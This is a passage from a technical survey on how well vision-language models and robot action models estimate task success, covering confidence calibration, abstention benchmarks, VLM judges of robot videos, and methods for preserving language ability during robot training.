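A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, which discourages overconfidence. The method also splits the confidence into one number for what the model sees and another for its reasoning, and combines them with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two (0.9 and 0.3 give 0.45). There were no labels for whether the model saw correctly, so the method trains the visual number towards a proxy that is high when masking parts of the image changes the model's output a lot and when the model is confident in the words it generates.

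Before this training, Qwen3-VL-4B, the other backbone in the TwinBrainVLA experiment, had an average ECE of 0.421 and an AUROC of 0.524 across thirteen benchmarks. Training improved these to 0.098 and 0.763. The original AUROC is the more worrying figure for anyone who plans to use a VLM without such training, because it is barely above chance. On CLEVR, a set of questions about simple geometric objects, the model had an ECE of only 0.025 before this training, but its AUROC was 0.517. It got 92% of the questions right and evidently gave a confidence of about 92% for all of them.

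Yang and colleagues examined where the trained confidence comes from. They replaced a model's written description of the image with a different one and checked whether the distribution of its confidence scores changed. The distribution barely changed in about 40% of cases for Qwen3-VL-4B and in 82 to 90% for the version trained by Xiao's method. Hiding the model's entire reasoning changed average confidence only slightly, lowering it by 0.043 in the untrained model and raising it by 0.012 in the trained one. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in the reasoning did not systematically lower confidence.

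Their explanation is that a model can reach a low ECE by learning how often it is right on problems of each difficulty, without checking the particular answer. The evidence is only suggestive, because the image stayed in the input throughout, and a model that judges from the image directly doesn't need its own description. The benchmarks are also mostly mathematical. But the possibility matters for robots, because we would expect a backbone with no other information to base its confidence on how difficult a task looks.

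### Agents that state their confidence while acting

Yu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in Action*, study a setting closer to the robot's. They tested agents in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things in a randomly generated world. The 30 tasks were split evenly into easy ones, such as finding a pig, medium ones, such as crafting a stone pickaxe, and hard ones, such as obtaining a diamond, which takes a long chain of tools and materials. An episode could last up to 6,000 steps.

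The three agents were GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model with image input; MineLLM, which combines an image encoder made for Minecraft with the 13-billion-parameter language model Vicuna; and STEVE, a LLaMA model fine-tuned for the game. Each agent stated its confidence after looking at the scene and again just before acting. The researchers checked the first answer against the game's internal data and the second against success on the task.

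They compared five ways of asking, which they call elicitation policies ("policy" here means a procedure for asking, not a robot controller). The plain version is a direct request for the model's confidence. In self-intervention, the model rates its own answer in a separate session. Chain-of-thought prompting has it reason step by step before the rating, and plan-and-solve has it write out a plan first. With Top-K, it gives several possible descriptions or plans and a probability for each.

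| Measure | Agent | Plain | Self-intervention | Chain-of-thought | Plan-and-solve | Top-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | GPT-4V | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| ECE | MineLLM | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| ECE | STEVE | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| AUROC | GPT-4V | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| AUROC | MineLLM | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| AUROC | STEVE | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

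Every method beat the plain question for every agent, and reasoning before the rating helped most. The agents were also tested with three "execution policies", which give them more to consider before they answer. Action sampling generates several possible actions, scenario reinterpretation has the agent look at the scene again with a different focus, and hypothetical reasoning adds questions such as "What if the object in front were not an obstacle?" With the plain question, all three together lowered GPT-4V's ECE from 0.27 to 0.17 and raised its AUROC from 0.69 to 0.83. They helped MineLLM less (AUROC from 0.53 to 0.62), and hypothetical reasoning on its own made STEVE's calibration worse with every way of asking.

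The two Minecraft models still perform poorly. MineLLM's best AUROC in the table is 0.64 and its best ECE is 0.34, so even its improved estimates are off by about a third on average. Yu, Shah and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had degraded the language of both models, which would fit the forgetting in VLAs. The comparison with GPT-4V can't confirm this, because GPT-4V was also a much stronger model to begin with. The agents also rated what they saw better than what they planned, with an AUROC of 0.79 for confidence in perception and 0.71 for confidence in reasoning.

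There are several reasons to read even GPT-4V's 0.83 cautiously. Each agent and method was tested on 150 episodes, five for each of 30 tasks, which is few for ECE. In a separate experiment, the researchers repeated each execution policy between 0 and 15 times. At zero repetitions no execution policy is used, so the three curves should start from the same ECE, but they start from 0.18, 0.25 and 0.23. Differences of that size between two ways of asking may therefore be noise. The tasks also range in difficulty from finding a tree to finding a diamond, which can inflate a pooled AUROC. Finally, each score is an average over the steps of an episode, so it includes what the agent saw while it was already succeeding or failing. A forecast from the first image would have less information.

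### One backbone, two policies

In Minecraft, the model that states the confidence also chooses the actions. A VLA's original backbone doesn't choose the robot's actions, so it can judge how hard the task looks but not how competent the policy is.

Suppose that two teams each attach an action expert to the same VLM and train only the expert, so that the VLM's weights stay frozen. On one particular scene, policy A succeeds 80% of the time and policy B 20%. The VLM receives the same image, instruction and question in both cases, and therefore gives the same answer $c$. If each policy makes half of the attempts, the expected Brier score is

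$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(c-0.8)^2 + 0.16\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(c-0.2)^2 + 0.16\right] = (c-0.5)^2 + 0.25$$

The best shared answer is 50%, which scores 0.25. Giving the correct chance for each policy would score 0.16. Better vision or reasoning in the VLM cannot close this gap of 0.09, because the input does not distinguish A from B. The shared answer would also look perfectly calibrated over the pooled attempts, half of which succeed, although it is off by 30 percentage points for each policy.

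The gap equals the variance of the policies' success rates, so the objection matters more when the policies differ more. One pair of real policies suggests that the gap can be small. The original OpenVLA and the version that Kim and colleagues modified share a backbone, Prismatic, and average 76.5% and 97.1% success on LIBERO. If every task had these average rates, the best shared estimate would be 86.8%, and its Brier score would be only about 0.01 worse than that of separate estimates. Still, an operator would be told to expect about 13 failures in 100 attempts, when one version fails 23 or 24 times and the other about 3.

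A VLM can misjudge the overall success rate and still rank scenes correctly. If B is a weaker version of A, both may fail more often in the same scenes, and the VLM could order the scenes correctly for both. When the policies have different strengths, the same ordering may not be right for both. If A succeeds 80% of the time with tins and 20% with cloths, and B does the reverse, a VLM that rates tins as easier will have an AUROC of 0.80 on A's attempts and 0.20 on B's, given equally many attempts with each object. Policies trained on different demonstrations may well differ in this way, and the differences need not match what looks hard to a person or to a model trained on internet data.

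### Adding the track record

The prompt could include each policy's past results, for example that policy A succeeded in 8 of its last 10 attempts at this task. The VLM would then no longer get the same question for both policies.

This can repair the difference in level, and it takes little data. If someone ignores the VLM and just reports the share of successes in $n$ earlier attempts on the same scene, the expected Brier score is

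$$p(1-p)\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

With $p$ at 0.8 or 0.2, ten earlier attempts give 0.176, and even two give 0.24, slightly better than the best shared answer. This calculation doesn't need a VLM, so the VLM is useful here only if it combines the record with the scene. For instance, the record might list three failures with upright glasses and seven successes with tins, and the image might show a glass. A VLM that connects the glass to the earlier failures would help on a new combination of objects, where there is no success rate to copy.

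It is uncertain whether VLMs make such connections reliably. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether language models can predict their own success on tasks. All the models were overconfident, although most did better than chance at telling successes from failures, and newer and larger models were generally no better at this. When the prompt included examples of their own failures, some models lowered their estimates and made much better decisions about which tasks to take on, while others did not. A model that gives too little weight to its own recorded failures may do the same with a robot's. The robot's record also goes out of date whenever someone fine-tunes the policy again.

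The other reply leaves the prompt alone and corrects the answers afterwards. One collects the VLM's estimates for a policy's past attempts along with the outcomes, and fits a curve from stated to observed chances. A common form is

$$\log\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p} = a + b\,\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

where $\hat p$ is the VLM's answer, $\tilde p$ is the corrected estimate, and $a$ and $b$ come from the data. Fitted separately to each policy, this fixes the example: an answer of 50% turns into 80% with $a \approx 1.39$ and into 20% with $a \approx -1.39$. It also suits the systematic overconfidence that Xuan and colleagues found, since a model that says 91% and is right a quarter of the time needs a large but regular correction.

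Recalibration cannot distinguish between scenes for which the VLM gave the same estimate. If the VLM's estimate is 80% for every scene and the policy succeeds 60% of the time, the corrected estimate is 60% for every scene. The Brier score improves from 0.28 to 0.24, but the AUROC stays at 0.5. As long as $b$ is positive, the order of the estimates stays the same and so does the AUROC. A negative $b$ reverses the order, which would make the VLM's answers about policy B and its cloths useful, but only because those answers were consistently wrong. Reversing the order helps little when the AUROC is near 0.5, as it is for Qwen3-VL-4B on its own answers.

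Yang and colleagues' worry about learned base rates applies here too. Recalibration maps each level of apparent difficulty to the policy's average success rate at that level, so a low ECE afterwards doesn't show whether the VLM noticed that this tin is lying on its side. That may be enough for an operator on familiar tasks, but the fitted curve may not hold on unfamiliar ones. Both replies also require someone to run the policy and record outcomes first. With enough outcomes, one could train the robot model on them directly.

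### Requests that no policy could carry out

For some instructions, the policy's competence hardly matters. If someone asks for a rubber duck and there is none on the table, A and B will both almost certainly fail, and a VLM can predict this from the image alone.

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboAbstention, a benchmark of 6,069 instructions that a robot should question or decline. The instructions are based on 250 images from each of five collections of robot and first-person scenes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the objects in each image with their states and sizes, fixed rules searched the lists for conflicts, and templates turned the conflicts into instructions. There are eight categories of instruction: those that refer to missing objects, could refer to any of several similar objects, are vague ("Move that over there"), depend on taste, are physically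 impossible, need a sense the robot lacks, contradict themselves, or ask for something that is already the case.

The VLMs acted as planners and were told to describe what they would do to complete the task. Another model, GPT-5.4 Mini, classified each response as acting or abstaining, and its labels matched human labels on 97.5% of 200 test cases.

| Model | All instructions | Missing object | One of several similar objects |
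|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 59.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8% | 47.7% | 3.8% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview | 16.5% | 31.7% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2% | 23.2% | 1.4% |

The figures are abstention rates, so higher is better. Gemini Robotics ER, which Google built for planning robot tasks, did no better than the general models. On physically impossible requests, such as putting a keyboard into a cup, the six models abstained in only 28 of 300 cases, though the benchmark has just 50 of these instructions. More reasoning did not help GPT-5.4 Mini, which abstained on 14.2% of all instructions with reasoning switched off and on 9.8% at the highest setting. In the largest group of GPT-5.4's mistakes (964 cases), the model picked one plausible target without asking. In another 430, it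 invented a target that was not in the scene.

Some of these mistakes would not be failed attempts. If there are two identical blocks on the table and the robot moves either one, the user may be happy, and a request to close a drawer that is already closed does no harm. The cases that matter for a success estimate are the missing objects, impossible placements and contradictions.

The default prompt also did not include permission to decline. Yeke and colleagues added an explicit policy on when to abstain and tested it on 1,000 instructions. Gemini Robotics ER's abstention rate rose from 18.2% to 90.8%, and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 15.4% to 88.3%. Adding examples of good responses brought the rates to 93.6% and 88.6%. The weights were the same, so much of the failure came from the prompt. This is encouraging for success estimates, since a model is more likely to express doubt when asked for its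 chance of success than when asked for a plan.

However, the size of the improvement is hard to interpret because every instruction in the benchmark calls for abstention, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. A test of whether a VLM can tell impossible requests from possible ones would pair each impossible instruction with a feasible one about the same image, ask for a chance of success for each, and measure how often the feasible request gets the higher estimate.

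## Asking a vision-language model during or after the attempt

Once an attempt is under way, an operator can give a VLM video as well as the first image, and can now ask whether the robot has completed the task. Most recent studies of VLMs as judges of robot video use this question. The answer is often a number between 0 and 1, as a success estimate would be, but until the attempt ends, it indicates whether the robot has already completed the task rather than how likely it is to succeed.

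### Has it succeeded, or will it?

Let $S_t = 1$ if the task is complete at time $t$ and $S_t = 0$ if it is not. Recognition means estimating

$$P(S_t = 1 \mid \ell, o_{\le t})$$

A forecast estimates $p_t$, the probability that the attempt will end in success.

Suppose the gripper is carrying the tin of soup towards the basket, and the policy succeeds nine times out of ten from there. The right forecast is 0.9, but the right recognition score is close to 0 because the soup is not yet in the basket. An operator who stopped the robot whenever the recognition score was below 0.5 would stop every attempt at the start, when no task is complete. The two values are equal when time runs out, since $S_t = Y$ then.

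Many of the same papers also measure progress, the share of a task the robot has completed, which is not a forecast either. A robot that has stacked two of four glasses is halfway through, whether the third glass is easy to place or almost certain to topple the stack. The value network that Amin and colleagues trained for π\*0.6 comes closer to a forecast because it predicts the number of remaining steps, which depends on what the policy tends to do next.

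### Reading the answer from a video

Treating success detection as a question about a video goes back to *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023). The researchers called their approach SuccessVQA and built it on Flamingo, a pretrained VLM. Human raters watched recorded attempts and marked whether the task succeeded and, if so, the first frame that showed success. A majority vote settled disagreements about success, and the median of the marked frames became the "point of success". The researchers then split the recordings into non-overlapping training clips. Using clips let one model cover both tasks that depend on a final state and tasks that depend on a movement, which is visible only across several frames. Du and colleagues hypothesised that Flamingo's pretraining helped the detector cope with new wording and new scenes. Because the labels describe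 what has already happened, SuccessVQA tests whether a model can recognise success in a recording.

SuccessVQA needs labelled attempts for training. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, use pretrained VLMs as they are. The prompt shows the video up to time $t$, asserts that it shows a robot completing the instruction, and ends with "Decide whether the above statement is True or not" and an opening for the answer. The score is the log-probability that the language head gives to the word "True":

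$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to } t, \text{instruction})$$

Repeating this for increasingly long stretches of the same video gives a curve that should rise as the task nears completion. The main rival method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), shows a VLM the frames in shuffled order and asks it to write a progress value for each one. Chen and colleagues compared the two by value-order correlation, which is 1 if the scores rise in the order the frames were recorded and about 0 if they are unrelated to that order. They used successful attempts from their own ManiRewardBench and from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of academic robot datasets. The table also includes Robometer, a model trained specifically to score robot videos.

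| Model | Method | ManiRewardBench | Open X-Embodiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GVL (written numbers) | 0.316 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | TOPReward (probability of "True") | 0.942 | 0.874 |
| Molmo2-8B | GVL (written numbers) | −0.003 | −0.019 |
| Molmo2-8B | TOPReward (probability of "True") | 0.619 | 0.525 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GVL (written numbers) | – | 0.572 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TOPReward (probability of "True") | – | 0.430 |
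| Robometer-4B | trained progress score | 0.858 | 0.838 |

For the open models, the probability a model assigned to a word was far more informative than a number it wrote out. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble with producing numbers, but the comparison does not isolate that cause, since GVL also requires the model to order shuffled frames.

The correlation has another weakness. A score that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect 1 on successful attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore paired videos of successful attempts with instructions from other tasks, and the average $r_t$ fell from −1.68 to −5.04, so $r_t$ does depend on the instruction. These averages also show why $r_t$ is not usable as a probability. A log-probability of −1.68 means that even with the right instruction, the model gave "True" a probability of only about 19% on a typical successful attempt.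 The formula doesn't divide by the total probability of "True" and "False", so part of the remaining 81% may be on other words.

The score also depends on the prompt's format. Wrapping the same prompt in the models' usual chat format lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's average correlation from 0.945 to 0.500 on three of the robot datasets. Google's interface for Gemini requires a chat format, which may partly explain Gemini's weak result.

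Chen and colleagues use a more elaborate score to tell successful attempts from failed ones. For each stretch of video, they subtract the log-probability of "False" from that of "True", and they measure how much this margin grows from the first three stretches to the last three. They then ask a yes-or-no question about the whole video and subtract the log-probability of "No" from that of "Yes". They standardise both numbers over all the test videos and add them. On 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, the score had an AUROC of 0.939 with Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.965 with the 32B version, compared with 0.930 for Robometer's trained success detector. They compute the score after the attempt has ended, so it detects success rather than predicting it. Scoring a single new attempt would require the mean and spread from earlier ones, and the result would be a ranking score, not a chance of success.

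### How often the judges are right

RoboJev, which Josef Chen released as an independent researcher in October 2026, does output a probability. It is a VLM with 27 billion parameters that receives the instruction, ten frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other cameras. Its estimate is an answer-token probability for "true" against "false", computed after dividing the language head's scores for the two words by a temperature of 0.9, fitted on validation data. This moves the probabilities slightly away from 0.5. Chen adapted RoboJev from JEV-27B-VL by training a small set of additional weights in the language model on 52,598 episodes. The image encoder stayed frozen, and for some of the data a penalty kept the answers close to those of the original model.

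The table compares RoboJev with JEV-27B-VL on identical inputs. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model labels correctly. The SO-101 is a robot arm that appears often in RoboJev's training data. The "unseen" attempts come from eight combinations of laboratory, robot, camera and scene that do not appear in that data.

| Test | Model | Balanced accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
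|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 (268 attempts) | RoboJev | 95.2% | 0.993 | 0.032 |
| SO-101 (268 attempts) | JEV-27B-VL | 88.1% | 0.979 | 0.114 |
| Unseen (459 attempts) | RoboJev | 78.2% | 0.890 | 0.148 |
| Unseen (459 attempts) | JEV-27B-VL | 79.4% | 0.900 | – |

The robot training helped on the familiar SO-101 arm but not elsewhere. RoboJev did slightly worse than the base model on unseen set-ups, but this could be chance, as the 95% interval for the difference in AUROC runs from −0.022 to 0.003. The gain on the SO-101 may come mostly from familiar tasks. On two tasks that Chen left out of the training data, RoboJev's balanced accuracy was 92.5% and the base model's was 91.3%, a difference of one attempt out of 80.

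RoboJev's calibration did not transfer to unseen set-ups either, and its probabilities there were often lower than the actual success rates. They were still informative, with a Brier score of 0.162, whereas always giving the average success rate of 57% would score about 0.245. Anyone using such a judge in a new laboratory would need some labelled attempts from there to correct its probabilities.

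These results come from one author and a single training run, and Chen looked at the test sets while developing the model, so the results may be somewhat optimistic. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol labeled 10,216 of the training episodes, and RoboJev may have learned their mistakes.

In *OSCAR*, Wu and Gao (2026) use a general-purpose VLM as the judge. OSCAR is a world model, a network that generates a video of what a robot's actions would lead to, and the researchers use it to evaluate policies without running a real robot. OpenAI's GPT-5 receives 32 frames of each generated video and the instruction, and returns a yes-or-no verdict, a progress score from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason. Wu and Gao tested the judge on 100 videos of real attempts with human labels, half of them successes. GPT-5's verdict matched the human label for 45 of the 50 failures (a specificity of 0.90) but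 only 33 of the 50 successes (a recall of 0.66), or 78 videos in total.

Wu and Gao conclude that the judge under-reports success, but this depends on how often the policy succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$, the judge will report a success rate of

$$q = 0.66\,p + 0.10\,(1 - p)$$

At $p = 0.5$, this gives 0.38, which is too low. At $p = 0.1$, it gives about 0.16, which is too high, and only 42% of the attempts that the judge calls successes are real successes. The estimate changes from too high to too low at a true success rate of about 23%. Solving for $p$ gives the correction $p = (q - 0.10)/0.56$, but recall and specificity were each measured on 50 videos, and both could change with a different camera or robot.

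*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs as judges on a harder set of 611 simulated attempts by three policies to pick up an object from among clutter. The VLMs were asked to sort each attempt into one of five categories: success, no attempt to grasp, wrong object, collision with clutter, or failed grasp. They received eight frames of the attempt and an image with the target marked by a red box. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the best average accuracy, 51.6%, and the general model Gemini 3.1 reached 51.2%.

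Sorting failures into kinds is harder than telling whether an attempt succeeded. Guru and colleagues also publish how often the two Gemini models confused each category with every other. Merging the four kinds of failure in those results gives the two Gemini rows below. The last row is for a trivial judge that calls every attempt a failure.

| Judge | Test | Successes recognised | Failures recognised | Overall accuracy |
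|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 real videos (Wu and Gao) | 66% | 90% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 611 simulated attempts | 84% | 78% | 79% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 611 simulated attempts | 13% | 98% | 85% |
| Always "failure" | 611 simulated attempts | 0% | 100% | 85% |

Gemini Robotics-ER recognised only 12 of 92 successes and labelled 62 of the other 80 as failed grasps. Its overall accuracy is higher than Gemini 3.1's only because 85% of the attempts failed. Gemini 3.1 made the opposite mistake and labelled 74 of 159 failed grasps as successes, so fewer than half of the attempts it called successful had succeeded.

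The set-up may explain part of this. The simulator ended an attempt as soon as the robot lifted the object, so the last frame may show an object that has barely left the table. A yes-or-no question might also have given different results from a choice among five categories. However, a firm grasp looks much like a near miss in many real videos too. A person who labelled 200 public robot videos for the RoboJev tests also found 65 of them too unclear to judge.

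Using only the last frame from each camera lowered RoboJev's AUROC on unseen set-ups from 0.890 to 0.776.

### Forecasting from the video

All the results so far concern recognition or progress. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing a forecast in *Spotter*. They used Cosmos Policy, a robot policy that also predicts future observations, on simulated pick-and-place tasks. They saved the simulator's state at a chosen moment, restarted the policy from there eight times with different random seeds, and recorded whether the object was in the gripper after 32 steps. They paired every successful continuation with every failed one from the same moment and counted how often a VLM scored the successful one higher. The VLM received only images from around the saved moment. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

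| Judge | Shortly before a normal grasp | Just after a failed grasp |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57% | 53% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 53% | 51% |

These numbers are close to chance, but they don't rule out that a VLM can forecast success. All eight continuations start from the same state, with the same instruction and history, so the probability $p_t$ is the same for all of them. A judge that knew $p_t$ perfectly would give all eight the same score and get 50%. The continuations differ only because of the random seed, and Li and colleagues note that the differences are slight. The test shows that a VLM can't tell from the current images which continuation will succeed, but not whether it could tell a state with a 90% chance of success from one with a 30% chance, which is what an operator needs.

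Li and colleagues later built a system that gives a VLM more information. While the policy runs, a small VLM checks each short stretch of movement and flags anything suspicious. After two flags in a row, or at once if the gripper seems to have closed on nothing, a judge examines the flagged stretch, the history of the episode and the robot's own position readings. It can leave the policy alone, repair the error with simple movements, or give up. With Qwen in both roles, the policy running alone on the same scene failed in about 85% of the episodes in which the judge intervened. The policies failed in only about a third of all episodes, so an intervention was a strong sign of coming failure. The 85% does not count failures in which the judge never intervened, so it doesn't measure how many failures the system catches.

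Recognising an error can produce a good forecast if one also knows how the policy recovers from errors. Let $G$ be the event that the grasp has failed. If the rest of the attempt depends on the video only through $G$, then

$$P(Y=1 \mid o_{\le t}) = P(G \mid o_{\le t})\,P(Y=1 \mid G) + \bigl(1 - P(G \mid o_{\le t})\bigr)\,P(Y=1 \mid \text{not } G)$$

$P(G \mid o_{\le t})$ comes from the VLM, and the other two numbers come from the policy's track record. Suppose the VLM gives a 90% probability that the gripper missed, and the policy succeeds in 80% of attempts after a good grasp. The forecast is 0.17 if the policy recovers from 10% of its misses, and 0.62 for the same video if it recovers from 60%.

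Current policies seem to be near the lower of these recovery rates. Li and colleagues stopped Cosmos Policy and π0.5 at failed grasps and gave each three more tries, but the policies lifted the object in fewer than one case in ten. Neither describing the error to the policy in words nor fine-tuning on recordings of recoveries helped much. For policies like these, a VLM that reliably notices a missed grasp can forecast the outcome fairly well, but its forecast would need revising once someone trained the policy to recover.

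### What a separate judge adds and lacks

The main advantage of a separate judge is that it keeps its language ability, because it doesn't go through the policy's robot training. Chat formatting sharply affects TOPReward, so even an undamaged model needs the checks on readable answers and total probability.

A separate judge also does not learn from the policy's demonstrations. Li and colleagues tested several methods for scoring a policy's candidate actions, including one built into Cosmos Policy. Some were clearly better than chance in normal states but did much worse after a failed grasp, which the researchers attributed to training only on successful demonstrations. In Guru and colleagues' cluttered scenes, the policies often went for the wrong object, and Gemini 3.1 correctly identified 126 of 157 such attempts. However, a red box marked the target, which would not be available to a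 robot in a kitchen. The judge is also less independent if it is the policy's own backbone, because the two may then misperceive the same objects.

A vision-language model judging the attempt has no access to the policy's internal state, which may contain signs of trouble before anything is visible on camera. The cameras also show little about force, so a loose grip can look like a firm one until the object slips.

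Some vision-language models may be fast enough to judge an attempt while it is under way. RoboJev takes about 0.26 seconds per answer on an Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU, not counting the time to load and decode the video. The π0.5 policy in the tests of Guru and colleagues executed eight movements of 66 milliseconds before computing new ones, so a judge that fast could answer once in each of these half-second intervals. Larger models take longer, and waiting for them slows the robot. Spotter avoids most of the waiting by letting the policy continue while the VLMs work, up to a fixed number of stretches ahead. With Qwen as the judge, successful episodes still took 13 to 16 seconds longer than without supervision, and one of the policies needed only 34 seconds on its own.

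A robot that keeps acting while the VLM judges an attempt may have moved on by the time the judgment arrives. This does little harm after a missed grasp, because the arm can return to where it was. If the robot has knocked an object over, the VLM can often find it again on the table. But Li and colleagues point out that once an object has fallen to the floor out of view, no supervision that waits for the error can save the attempt. They suggest that preventing such errors may require a world model that simulates an action's effects before the robot carries it out.

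## Keeping or restoring language ability in an action-trained model

A separate judge can answer questions but has no access to the policy's internal states. If a VLA could still answer questions after action fine-tuning, the network that moves the arm could also give the success estimate. Builders can protect the model's language ability during robot training or restore it afterwards.

The most obvious way to protect language ability is to freeze the backbone and train only a new action expert. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence tried this in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* and report 0% performance. They attribute the failure to VLMs not having trained on robot data, so their internal states lack much of what control requires. If they are right, some part of the network that processes the images has to learn from robot data.

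### Mixing image questions into the robot data

Co-training mixes captions and question-answer pairs about ordinary images into the robot demonstrations. This counteracts the tendency of action training to lower the scores of words. For a text example whose correct next word is "Yes", the gradient of the loss with respect to the score of "Yes" is $p_{\text{Yes}} - 1$. This is negative, so training on the example raises the score, while training on examples with action tokens as targets lowers it. The network can do well on both kinds of example only if it learns to tell from the prompt whether to answer or move.

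Driess and colleagues co-trained a general robot model on data from twelve robot configurations along with captions, questions about images, and examples of locating objects. They write that the model loses less of its knowledge when trained with such data. The method needs no change to the architecture, but the builder must choose the ratio of robot data to other data. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Actions as Language* that finding a good ratio takes many training runs and robot tests, which few groups have the resources to do for models with billions of parameters.

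Hancock and colleagues also tested two publicly available co-trained VLAs, π0.5 and the 7-billion-parameter MolmoAct. π0.5 did badly, as it had in Aissi and colleagues' tests. It scored 10.0 on questions about text in photographs (TextVQA) and 4.6 on questions about scanned documents (DocVQA). It scored 27.0 on diagram questions (AI2D), about what guessing among four options would give. On the yes-or-no questions of MME, it scored 1,061.9 out of 2,800, while random guessing earns about 1,050.

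MolmoAct kept much more, scoring 57.5 on TextVQA, 58.7 on DocVQA and 55.9 on questions about charts. However, it scored only 2.0 on AI2D and 1.2 on MMStar, which are both multiple-choice benchmarks. Random guessing would get about a quarter of the answers right, so MolmoAct probably failed to give its answers in the required form. If an operator asked this model for a success estimate, it might give a usable answer to an open question but not to a multiple-choice one.

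### Stopping the action expert's gradients

Driess and colleagues combine co-training with a change to the learning process that they call knowledge insulation. As in π0.7, the backbone learns to predict FAST tokens while the action expert learns to generate continuous movements, and no gradients pass from the expert to the backbone. When the robot runs, only the expert generates movements, which is faster than generating action tokens one by one.

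The training loss has a part for tokens and a part for continuous movements:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_j M_j \log p_\theta(\hat\ell_{j+1} \mid x_{1:j}) \;+\; \alpha\, M^{\text{act}} \left\lVert \omega - a_{1:H} - f_\theta^a(a_{1:H}^{\tau,\omega}) \right\rVert^2$$

The first part of the loss covers both words and FAST tokens. In the second part, $a_{1:H}$ is the demonstrated movement, $\omega$ is random noise, $a_{1:H}^{\tau,\omega}$ is a mixture of the two, and $f_\theta^a$ is the expert's prediction of the direction between the noise and the movement. The masks $M_j$ and $M^{\text{act}}$ switch parts of the loss on or off for each example, so a captioned photograph contributes only to the first part. The number $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second part.

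The expert reads the backbone through attention, in which each position in the network takes a weighted average of vectors from other positions. For the expert's positions, the result is

$$E_a = P_{ab}\,\text{sg}(V_b) + P_{aa} V_a$$

where $V_b$ are the backbone's vectors, $V_a$ are the expert's own, and $P_{ab}$ and $P_{aa}$ are the attention weights. The operation $\text{sg}$, for stop-gradient, passes its input through unchanged but has a derivative of zero. The backbone vectors that help determine $P_{ab}$ get the same treatment. The expert therefore uses everything the backbone computes, while the path by which a randomly initialised expert could damage the backbone is closed.

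Stopping the gradients removes one cause of forgetting, but the action tokens still train the backbone and lower the score of "Yes" whenever the target is a movement. Driess and colleagues need this training because without it the backbone would be as unsuited to control as a frozen one. They rely on the image-text data to counteract the forgetting it causes.

In one test, a robot was told to put a spoon in a bin. The insulated model completed the task, while π0, which trains on robot data alone and lets the expert's gradients through, ignored the instruction and picked up a piece of trash. π0 also needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance on clearing a table. Training on both kinds of movement takes about 20% more computation per step, but the faster learning more than makes up for it. On the public DROID tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and π0 scored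 0.49 ± 0.09, a difference too small to show clearly which is better.

Stopping the gradients and adding image-text data partly substitute for each other. A model trained with image-text data but without the stop-gradient also followed instructions well in some tests, and removing the data hurt this model most. The data also helped models with the stop-gradient handle objects they had not seen in training.

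### Why the evidence on co-training conflicts

When Yu and colleagues, who developed TwinBrainVLA, trained Qwen models on general image questions and robot data in a 1:1 ratio, the models' ability to answer questions still collapsed. They conclude that co-training only mitigates the symptoms. This does not necessarily contradict Driess and colleagues, because Yu and colleagues tested their models on benchmark questions, whereas Driess and colleagues measured how well robots completed tasks and whether they went for the object named in the instruction. A robot can respond correctly to "put the spoon in the bin" and still be unable to write "yes". Driess and colleagues report no question-answering scores for the insulated model, although their training data included VQAv2, the benchmark on which Aissi and colleagues found that π0.5 had collapsed.

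The training set-ups also differed. Yu and colleagues do not specify the action head for their co-training experiment. In the main TwinBrainVLA models, gradients from a flow-matching expert flow back into the VLM that provides its input. If the co-training experiment used the same set-up, the image questions had to compensate for damage that blocking those gradients would have prevented.

The 1:1 ratio counts examples, but each loss's effect on the shared weights also depends on its size and weighting. With flow matching and no stop-gradient, changing $\alpha$ shifts the balance between words and movements even if the data stay the same. In the insulated model, the two parts of the loss act on separate weights, so Driess and colleagues can set $\alpha$ to 1. They do not state their data ratio, so we can't tell from the two papers whether one model saw relatively more text.

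The scale and variety of the data may matter too. Driess and colleagues used several large collections of captions and questions, and added web images of indoor scenes and household objects, with boxes marking the objects. Yu and colleagues describe their data only as general visual question answering.

The timing of co-training could explain why π0.5 did so badly in the tests by Hancock and by Aissi. According to Driess and colleagues, π0.5 first learned from FAST tokens and received its randomly initialised action expert in a later stage. Later fine-tuning for a particular robot, usually on robot data alone, can also make the model lose its language ability.

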